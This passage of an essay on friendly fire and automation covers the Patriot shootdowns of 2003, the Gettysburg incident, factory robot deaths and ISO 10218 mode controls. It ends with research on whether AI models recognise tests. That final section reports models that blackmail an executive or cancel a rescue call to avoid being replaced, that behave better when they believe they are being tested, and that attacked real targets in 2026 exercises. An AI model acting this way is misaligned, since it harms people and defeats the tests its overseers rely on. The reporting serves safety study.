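None of the weapons seems to have had a working limit on where it could shoot that didn't depend on whatever had gone wrong. The officer who gave the order on the Yūgiri was also supposed to know where the jet was, and the Jagvivek's safety depended on its crew learning about the closed area. A separate limit, such as an end-stop or a switch that cuts off firing in certain directions, can protect people whichever part or person fails. It works best for guns, because a missile can turn after launch.

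Keeping a weapon from firing is not always safe, even in an exercise. In 2013 a control team launched a target drone straight at the cruiser USS Chancellorsville to test the crew's ability to defend it. The team then ordered the drone to turn away, but it did not respond. According to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, the ship's weapon system recommended firing at the drone, but the crew ignored the recommendation. The drone hit the ship and started a fire, and two people suffered minor burns.

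The navy's report attributed the collision mainly to equipment malfunctions, but the commander of the Pacific Fleet, Admiral Harry Harris, wrote that virtually everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely. The crew were right that nobody was attacking them, but the weapon system had assessed the danger correctly, because a drone on a collision course was dangerous whatever its controllers intended. An interlock that kept the ship from firing during the exercise would have left the crew just as exposed.

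## Air defences that shot down friendly aircraft in war

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews knew they were at war, and Iraq was firing missiles at the coalition. But they had trained for heavy missile attacks and were instead watching a sky full of friendly aircraft.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar detects, and launchers. In 2003, the batteries' job was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the American defence secretary, they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

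### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

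The computer identified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the Tornado had descended rapidly from 23,000 feet and was about 16 miles from the battery. Any pilot flying home in that direction might have descended the same way.

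Either of two IFF codes might have saved the Tornado. The battery could send queries in the encrypted code, Mode 4, but the Tornado's equipment for answering them was not working. Ground crew had tested that equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew could not follow them because they didn't know about the fault.

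Every coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted identification mode, but the battery had not loaded its codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had stopped the Tornado from sending any identification signal.

The battery also lacked information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had known more about what was in the airspace. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and crews have a strong reason not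 to wait when they think a missile is a minute away.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation put more of the blame on the Tornado, whose IFF had failed, and found that the battery's crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes. The British view is more useful for preventing a repeat, because some IFF sets will fail over thousands of flights, and a battery that treats a missing reply as a sign of a missile is likely to fire at one of those aircraft eventually.

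### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The pilot of an American F-16 attacked the radar of a friendly Patriot battery after it mistakenly tracked the jet as a target, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board adds that the battery had looked like an enemy missile system.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official account from a US Central Command summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake. Each report increased the operators' confidence in the others, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary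 did not explain how anyone had confused a plane with a much faster missile.

Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the army's efforts after 2003 to keep Patriot operators more alert, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any shot, so the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

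On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the missile neared the supposed target, it turned on its own seeker, which detected the F/A-18 instead.

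If Hawley is right, the order had much the same flaw as the Saratoga's "arm and tune", except that with the launcher in automatic mode, no operator at the firing step could ask whether the order was real. Keeping the launcher on standby was a sensible safeguard, but in that mode, taking it off standby was the same act as firing it.

A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, gives a third version, in which the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved without independently checking the information. The sources therefore disagree on whether the launch was ordered, approved by the operator, or automatic and unintended. Hawley probably knew more about the system than the reporters did, and his version explains why a plane could appear as a missile, which the official summary doesn't. But he was writing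 fourteen years later, and the official summary says the command centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, but doesn't specify which.

The accounts also differ on whether the second battery's report was independent evidence. If interference had created the false track at both batteries, the second report repeated the first error, and the operators had no good way to know that.

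### Preparing for a missile war

The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's procedures, displays and software were poorly suited to the war. The system was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust its software, as they would need to under heavy missile attack. In 30 days of fighting, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and the Board puts the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1.

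The ratio of real missiles to friendly sorties affects how far operators should trust a system's missile reports. Suppose that a system recognises every real missile and mistakes only 1 in 10,000 friendly sorties for one. In the actual war, it would have reported nine real missiles and about four false ones, so its missile reports would have been right about 69 percent of the time, and telling operators to trust them would have been bad advice. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles, the same advice would have been good, because the reports would have been right more than 99 percent of the time.

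The Patriot crews seem to have carried expectations from their training into a real war, the reverse of mistaking an exercise for an attack. A crew who mistake a drill for an attack fail to allow for how common simulated attacks are. In a drill, the trainers supply the missiles, so a missile symbol is presumably correct nearly every time. The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats, but not the threats specific to Iraq or how to identify false alarms.

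Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence of the 1970s that was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space and had faced hardly any friendly traffic. Patriot worked much lower, where tracks are more numerous and ambiguous. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles moved too fast for a person to manage every step, and the army left the war very confident in the mode.

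Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the automatic mode, and he says that the army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. He has an interest in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control, and the army's own inquiry criticised crew training for using "rote drills" that left little room for critical thinking. The Patriot crews had learned to act on a symbol, much as the F-14 pilot who shot down the Phantom in 1987 had learned to act decisively on a code word.

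The crews also had to stay alert while almost nothing happened. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably under those conditions. He also argues that if the crew is poorly trained, such a system is in practice fully automatic.

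The Board writes that Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. This did not surprise the Board, but it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission. The rule made another friendly shootdown much less likely, but it effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping.

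The army later changed its training, and instructors now encourage crews to question the system's classifications. Under a later army manual that Brookings quotes, crews may engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The manual-mode rule doesn't protect an aircraft that the computer mistakes for one of the missiles usually engaged automatically, and it had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

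### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The carrier's jets struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles. As F/A-18s returned to the carrier, the Gettysburg's crew mistook one for an anti-ship missile and fired at it, then fired at a second jet about a minute later.

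The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the navy's investigation.

The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) had failed repeatedly for weeks, and the data network that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The console operators believed both were working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch team had taken over while the jets were returning, and that nobody had told them about the IFF fault. Observers aboard thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar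 coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain could have ordered the ship to cease fire but did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report.

The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes this to too little training together, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard. The last presumably means nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

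Software was part of the problem. A navy official told reporters that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and another said the navy had spent over $55 million fixing weaknesses in Aegis, the ships' automated combat system. But the investigators held the captain responsible for the shot and did not find that the system had fired on its own.

Months before the findings came out, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three similar cruisers, offered a more technical explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that the ship's missile system will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid encrypted reply, but that such replies were getting stuck in the ship's software. If so, the interlock may have been sound but never received the replies. The later admission of a fleet-wide IFF fault supports part of this. However, Eyer relied on unnamed sources,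 and he called the shootdown inevitable, while the investigation found it entirely avoidable.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

It is less clear what shot down the three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests ground-based missiles. It said Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, and that all six crew members ejected safely.

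Two days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets, citing three people familiar with early reports. TWZ could not confirm this in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, but thought the damage to one jet fitted an air-to-air missile. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites separate reporting by Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired. Janes called the Journal's single-fighter account uncorroborated, and Air Data News reported that neither government had confirmed which weapon was responsible.

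A Kuwaiti fighter most likely shot down the aircraft, since two news organisations reported it and the damage seems to fit. However, their sources may have relied on the same early reports. No inquiry's findings appear to have become public by early December, when the Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. If a pilot did fire the missiles, the case offers little evidence about automated batteries on the ground, and it would be a mistake to add it to Patriot's record.

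On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected safely near the Strait of Hormuz after American forces fired on the jet, an official told Toropin. But the military was still investigating two days later.

### The missing denominators

Patriot's 2003 record is unusual because it can be used to estimate an error rate. Hawley counts 11 engagements, of which two, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. He calls them all ballistic missile engagements, although the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Across the 41,000 sorties, the two losses come to about 1 in 20,000. The Defense Science Board notes that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make a shootdown roughly a one-in-a-million event.

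The risk to a pilot on each flight was very small. But a crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are right, and none of these figures quite measures that. Hawley's 18 percent covers only the cases in which the battery fired. If crews had also seen ten false missiles and held their fire, the symbol would have been right in only 9 of 21 cases. The computer would then seem much less reliable than the 18 percent suggests, and its operators much better at catching its mistakes.

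Nobody seems to have published that number. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives a partial count of decisions not to fire, reporting that Patriot batteries did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. But Central Command had not announced how many Patriot missiles the batteries launched in all.

Records from the 1991 war suggest that false tracks were common. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets* lists at least 60 false alarms of missile attack, and separately describes Patriots that fired at false targets. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. A missile fired at a false target usually hits nothing, so these errors leave no wreckage and attract little attention. According to Hawley, the missile that killed White was also fired at a false target, but his aircraft was in its path.

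The count of Houthi attacks measures how often the navy faced a threat, but not how many returning jets its ships identified correctly, so comparing the Gettysburg with Patriot would be guesswork. The comparison is even harder because the Defense Science Board's full report is classified and the navy removed many of the conclusions from its published investigation of the Gettysburg.

### Whether automation is to blame

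Patriot offers the best evidence that automation contributes to these losses. The computer mislabelled both aircraft, and the army had taught its crews to trust such labels. Hawley adds that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. He is not the only critic, as the British inquiry blamed the classification criteria and the Defense Science Board recommended more human control.

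The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot, so Brookings goes too far in suggesting that automation was probably enough by itself to cause the loss. The inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation of the battery among the causes. It meant that the crew, who launched the missile, were working apart from their headquarters, not that the machine was acting without them.

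People also fire on their own side when no computer is advising them. On 23 March 2003, the day the Tornado was shot down, an American A-10 attack jet fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) says that investigators blamed poor communications and a changed battle plan, among other things, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately given what they knew. Both inquiries into the Patriot crew's actions reached a similar conclusion.

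The A-10 case shows that removing automation would not end friendly fire, but not whether automation makes it more or less common. Answering that question would require comparing crews in manual and automatic modes against similar tracks, and the war provided no such comparison. Hawley does not want to abandon automation, because he thinks people could not keep up without it when many ballistic missiles arrive together.

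Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, suggests accepting more risk to the machine, so that it can wait or move closer before it fires. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The risk would be easier to accept for an unmanned launcher than for a Patriot battery, whose soldiers would have to wait beside a radar that they believed a missile was about to hit.

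## Injuries from civilian robots during testing, teaching and maintenance

When a factory robot crushes a worker, it does so by accident, usually while making a programmed movement, and not because it has judged the worker to be an attacker. But some of these accidents resemble cases in which an exercise is mistaken for a real attack, because the person is wrong about the robot's mode, the setting that determines whether it runs by itself or moves only under a person's control. A technician who thinks a robot has stopped for repairs, when its controller is still set for production, makes much the same mistake as the Saratoga's officers, who thought they were rehearsing when their launcher was ready to fire.

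### What the injury records show

For *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the person. Layne found mentions of maintenance in 24 of the 41 records (59 percent). The task is known for 17 of those 24 deaths, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

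Maintenance appears in 42 percent of the cases from 1992 to 2004 and 73 percent of those from 2005 to 2017. Better record-keeping probably explains part of the rise. The census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, and the share of records that include the type of robot rose from 53 to 91 percent. Short records may leave out the maintenance, so the true share for the whole period could be higher than 59 percent.

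The technical manual of OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing, set-up or repair. Fences keep most people away during production, so the people within reach are mainly those who set up, program or repair the machine. A high share of accidents during such work therefore doesn't mean that an hour of maintenance is more dangerous than an hour of production spent equally close to the robot. Workers injured during maintenance also weren't necessarily wrong about the robot's mode. Some probably knew that it was running and went in anyway, and the manual calls over-familiarity the most common problem.

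Nonfatal injuries are more common than deaths but harder to count. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that OSHA received from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly cutting off fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019, all but 14 in manufacturing. Its yearly figures, which range from 27 to 49, need some caution because it dates the lowest to 2007, before the period it covers. The two totals are not comparable because the American one covers only severe injuries.

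*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, explains that injury records have no standard code for robots. Researchers therefore search by keyword, which returns irrelevant cases and misses relevant ones. The 20 most recent entries in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" run from January 2019 to February 2024 and include a death from natural causes. They omit a February 2019 case in which a robotic arm ruptured a worker's intestines.

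Layne's count remains the standard American figure, and NIOSH's overview *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024, updated October 2026) still cites it. The count's data stop in 2017 and mostly concern traditional industrial robots, so it is weak evidence about newer machines that move among people.

### A death between two zones

On 7 July 2015 a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches. Both sides in a later lawsuit agreed on the most likely course of events, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan set out in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021).

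The assembly line had six zones separated by movable walls, which came partly down during production so robots could pass parts across. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button at its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone then stopped and its walls rose, while the other zones kept working. The worker also had to attach a tagged lock so the door could not close, a procedure called lockout.

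A robot in zone 150 got stuck while reaching over the wall into zone 140 for a misaligned hitch. Holbrook shut down zone 150 and went in. To free the robot, she had to guide it from inside zone 140 with its teach pendant, a wired hand-held control. The rules required her to leave zone 150 and enter zone 140 through its door. For unknown reasons, she instead climbed over the wall, which had stayed down because the stuck robot was lying across it.

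Nobody had opened zone 140's door, so its robots stayed in production and the wall on its far side stayed down. Sensors in the zone checked whether each fixture held a part, but a shift of four millimetres could make a full fixture register as empty. After Holbrook moved the stuck robot, the sensors apparently gave a false "empty" reading. A robot from zone 130 reached in with a new hitch and crushed her head.

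The line's computer could detect a person only through the doors. The sensors behind them detected only parts, so the program had no way to represent "someone is in zone 140", much as the ship's computer in the earlier example had no category for an exercise. The robot could move while someone was inside even if every component of the entry system was working.

Within hours, the line had a new program that also stopped the neighbouring zones when any door opened. This would probably have saved Holbrook, because she had already shut down zone 150. According to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*, state inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine, and they proposed a $7,000 fine. Lockout works only if each worker follows the procedure every time. The new program depends less on workers doing so, but the factory loses more production during each repair.

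Holbrook's husband argued that the line should have worked this way from the start. Prodomax, the company that had built the line, argued that Holbrook's failure to follow the safety rules defeated the claims over the product. The judge ruled that the program was part of the product's design and dismissed the claim of ordinary negligence, but let the rest of the case against Prodomax proceed.

### Tests with the robot in automatic operation

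A repair usually ends with a test, which may require the robot to run as it does in production. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots and asked the operator to restart them. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which reproduces OSHA's account, the worker watched two complete cycles without trouble. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the arm came down and killed the worker. The worker was checking a repair, but the robot's program presumably ran that cycle like any other.

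OSHA's manual describes a similar accident in which a worker cleaned a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Dirt on the sensor had been keeping the robot still. Once clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

In the February 2019 accident that OSHA's search list omits, a worker looking for a fault in a laser went into a machine and closed its interlocked door behind him (The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*). Opening an interlocked door normally stops the machine, but this safeguard relies on everyone being outside when the door is closed, and the worker was inside.

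A better-known death happened on the evening of 7 November 2023 at a pepper-sorting plant in Goseong, South Korea. According to the police account in Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, a man in his forties from the robot's supplier was checking whether its sensor worked when the gripper grabbed him and crushed his face and chest. The police believed the sensor had registered him as a box. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* adds that he was preparing for a test run that sensor problems had already delayed by two days.

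The robot was not an advanced AI robot, only a machine that picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, a police investigator said, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death*. Such a machine may need only a signal that something is in the pick-up position, so it may not have looked at the man and misjudged him, as the headlines suggest. Early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, according to Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. Both explanations could be true, since a person may have left the robot able to move while the man stood where the boxes go. These accounts come from the first days of the inquiry and are weaker evidence than the court's account of Holbrook's death.

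### How the standards make the mode explicit

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers the complete installation around it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) lists new requirements for modes among the main changes. The United States adopted the revision as a national standard in October 2025. In September 2026 the European Union gave manufacturers who follow it a legal presumption that they meet the safety requirements it covers.

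Under the standard, a robot has a mode selector that locks in each position, typically with a removable key. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains that each position must be clearly identifiable and allow only one mode, and that an access code may replace the key. A technician who turns the selector to manual and takes the key knows which mode the robot is in and can prevent anyone else from changing it. The selector may also determine which commands the robot accepts. One robot's manual, *Safe Working Procedures*, instructs workers to select manual mode before going within the arm's reach, because this blocks commands from a computer link or a remote panel.

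In the ordinary manual mode, the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. An arm half a metre away therefore takes at least two seconds to reach a person, which is usually enough time to step back. A separate high-speed manual mode lacks this protection.

The person inside the fence holds an enabling switch, which normally has three positions. The robot can move only while the person keeps the switch in the middle position. It stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard, which covers both likely reactions to a fright. The switch therefore doesn't need to detect danger or the person's intentions.

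Part 2 of the standard limits the force and pressure of any contact where people and robots share a space without a fence. It distinguishes a body part that the robot pushes away from one that it traps against something, and uses pressure limits mainly for sharp edges and force limits for broad surfaces. These limits protect a person even if everyone is wrong about which mode the robot is in. They would rule out many of the fast, heavy movements that make industrial robots useful, so most large robots still need fences.

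The standard also sets a required level of reliability for each safety function. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at a maker of robot controls, gives one of the limits in the draft as 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours, or about one in 260 years of continuous running. This limit covers only equipment faults, not a person climbing over a wall or closing a door from the inside.

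Manual mode also cannot cover every test. A technician can guide an arm slowly past a sensor, but must eventually let the robot run by itself to find out whether it responds correctly in production. OSHA's manual forbids servicing in automatic mode unless safeguards stop the robot and prevent a restart. Under that rule, the worker in 2018 would have had to watch the third cycle from outside the cell.

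### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are meant to work where people do, which makes fences and locked doors less practical. Most still work in confined industrial spaces such as car factories and warehouses, according to Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). That may be changing. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics presented a humanoid it had designed to work safely close to people, as Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports.

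The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers humanoid robots only in part. Its definition of an industrial robot includes an arm on a mobile platform, so a humanoid's arms could qualify when it works in a factory. But the standard excludes hazards from the platform's movement, including a humanoid falling on somebody. Cutting the power, which makes most fixed robots safer, may cause a humanoid to collapse in mid-step. The standard also excludes service robots in places open to the public. It is written for workplaces where only working adults are near the robot, but a robot patrolling a shopping centre would meet small children with no safety training.

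### What carries over to armed machines

ISO 10218 does not apply to military or law-enforcement robots, but ANSI notes that designers can still use its principles for robots outside its scope, including military ones. Some of those principles would suit a weapon. On the Saratoga, the acquisition operator's console was reportedly in training mode while the launcher was armed. In Michigan, one zone had stopped while the next was still running. In both places, people relied on the state of one part of a system when the danger came from another. A single locked selector that set both the console and the launcher would have removed the mismatch on the Saratoga, but it would not have corrected the crew's misunderstanding.

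The enabling switch is a strict form of firing by consent, because the machine acts only while a person permits it. It suits a factory because a stopped robot is nearly always safer than a moving one, and an unnecessary stop usually results only in lost production. A defensive weapon, however, may let an attack through if it stops because its operator was wounded or dropped the switch in fright.

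Speed and force limits are even harder to apply to weapons, because a missile, unlike a robot arm, can't do its job slowly and gently. The nearest equivalent is to remove the explosive, but a practice missile without one still killed a man when it hit the Jagvivek in 1988.

The injury records show that people get hurt when a machine's controls don't register that someone has begun a repair or a test, even in factories with fences, written procedures and trained staff. The records can't be used to estimate how often an armed robot would mistake an actor in an exercise for an intruder, because factory robots don't have to make that distinction. A locked selector can signal to an armed robot's software that an exercise is under way, but if the selector is set to "live", the software still has to classify the person in front of it as a threat or not.

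## Whether AI models can tell a test from reality

A general AI model, the kind behind today's chatbots, can describe a camera image and follow an order in ordinary language. An armed robot could use one to judge whether the person in front of it is an attacker or an actor in a drill. The models in the studies below worked on office tasks, programming and computer networks, and none controlled a robot. The results are still relevant to armed robots because the researchers recorded both whether a model labeled a situation real and what it did next. In several hacking exercises in 2026, models attacked targets that turned out to be real companies and people.

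### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Researchers measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, mainly in two ways. They search its output for unprompted remarks about tests, including its chain of thought (the working text that many models write before they act), or they ask the model whether it is being tested. Searching misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down, and asking may create a suspicion that it would not otherwise have had.

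The two methods can give very different results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated hacking exercises with several models, including Mythos 5 from the American company Anthropic (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Mythos 5's chain of thought mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers mentioned such a test.

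*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier AISI study, used both methods on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its examples of real use came from records of AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. An AI model summarised the task in each record. The researchers then repeated the task in a simulation, in which another model played the user and made up the computer's responses. Because both sets contained the same tasks, the main clues to which was real were in how the user and the computer behaved.

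The models could hardly tell simulated transcripts from real ones. When they saw one of each side by side, most picked out the simulation less often than they would have by guessing. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time.

The researchers also placed the models in a fictional AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. All the models rated these scenarios as more test-like than the real programming records. But the researchers had no records of real sabotage opportunities for comparison, so the models may have reacted to the unusual task rather than to flaws in the simulation. Souly and colleagues point out that the same task would probably arouse the same suspicion if it ever came up in real use.

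A model can mention tests less often without being worse at recognising them. Across all the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 percent of cases without a chain of thought and 36.3 percent with one. The newer Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 and 17.1 percent. Yet when asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling the sabotage scenarios from real use.

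Those models date from 2025, and later ones vary widely. In the simulated hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the computer's responses were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent of runs, and the other models in less than 10 percent.

Models also sometimes mistake real use for a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. Even at this low rate, a model can misjudge more real tasks than it recognises tests, because real tasks can greatly outnumber tests. Suppose that a model recognises 90 percent of tests, mistakes 0.76 percent of real tasks for simulations, and meets one test in every 1,000 tasks. In 100,000 tasks, it would call 90 tests and about 759 real tasks simulated, so nearly nine in ten of those judgments would be wrong.

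A guard robot in peacetime would face the opposite ratio, with many drills and few attacks, so it would nearly always be right when it called something a drill. The share of real attacks that it mistook for drills could still be much higher than 0.76 percent, because an attack is the kind of unusual event that models associate with tests. A more realistic simulator would not fix this, because the attack itself misleads the model.

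### Conduct in scenarios that a model called real

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to prevent the replacement. In the version that also gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs.

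The researchers then added to Claude Opus 4's instructions that it was either in a test or in real use, and that it should consider which before acting. Over 500 runs, the model said the scenario was a test 64.8 percent of the time and real 21.4 percent of the time. In the rest, it did not say either way. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs it called real (about 59 of 107) and 6.5 percent of those it called a test (about 21 of 324).

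Anthropic recorded whether the model said the scenario was real or a test, but did not tell it that the executive was real in half the runs and fictional in the other half. Something else may therefore have influenced both the model's statement and its conduct. For example, a chain of thought about how contrived the emails were might have led the model to answer "test" and also made blackmail seem pointless. The model may also have decided on blackmail first and then described the situation to fit. The difference in blackmail rates is too large to put down to chance, but it doesn't show how much blackmail would fall if someone convinced the model that it was in a test. Anthropic adds that a chain of thought may not reflect what produced the model's actions. Still, the result suggests that a safety test can make a model look better than it would be in use.

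In another of Anthropic's scenarios, the executive was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services, an option meant for drills. Its instructions allowed this only if it was certain the alarm was false. Seven of the ten models whose results Anthropic reported cancelled the call in more than half of runs, which would have killed him. The researchers had excluded models that cancelled more than 1 percent of calls when they had no conflict with the executive, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result. In their reasoning, the models described the emergency as real and as a way to avoid replacement.

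Anthropic called this scenario extremely contrived, and the models are now old. But it illustrates a weakness in any "this is only a drill" control that the machine itself can operate, because a model can correctly judge that the emergency is real and still use the control.

In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described four more kinds of misconduct, including covert changes to code and help with fraud, again only in simulations. By the end of that July, AISI and several AI companies had cases with real victims to study.

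### The 2026 attacks on real targets

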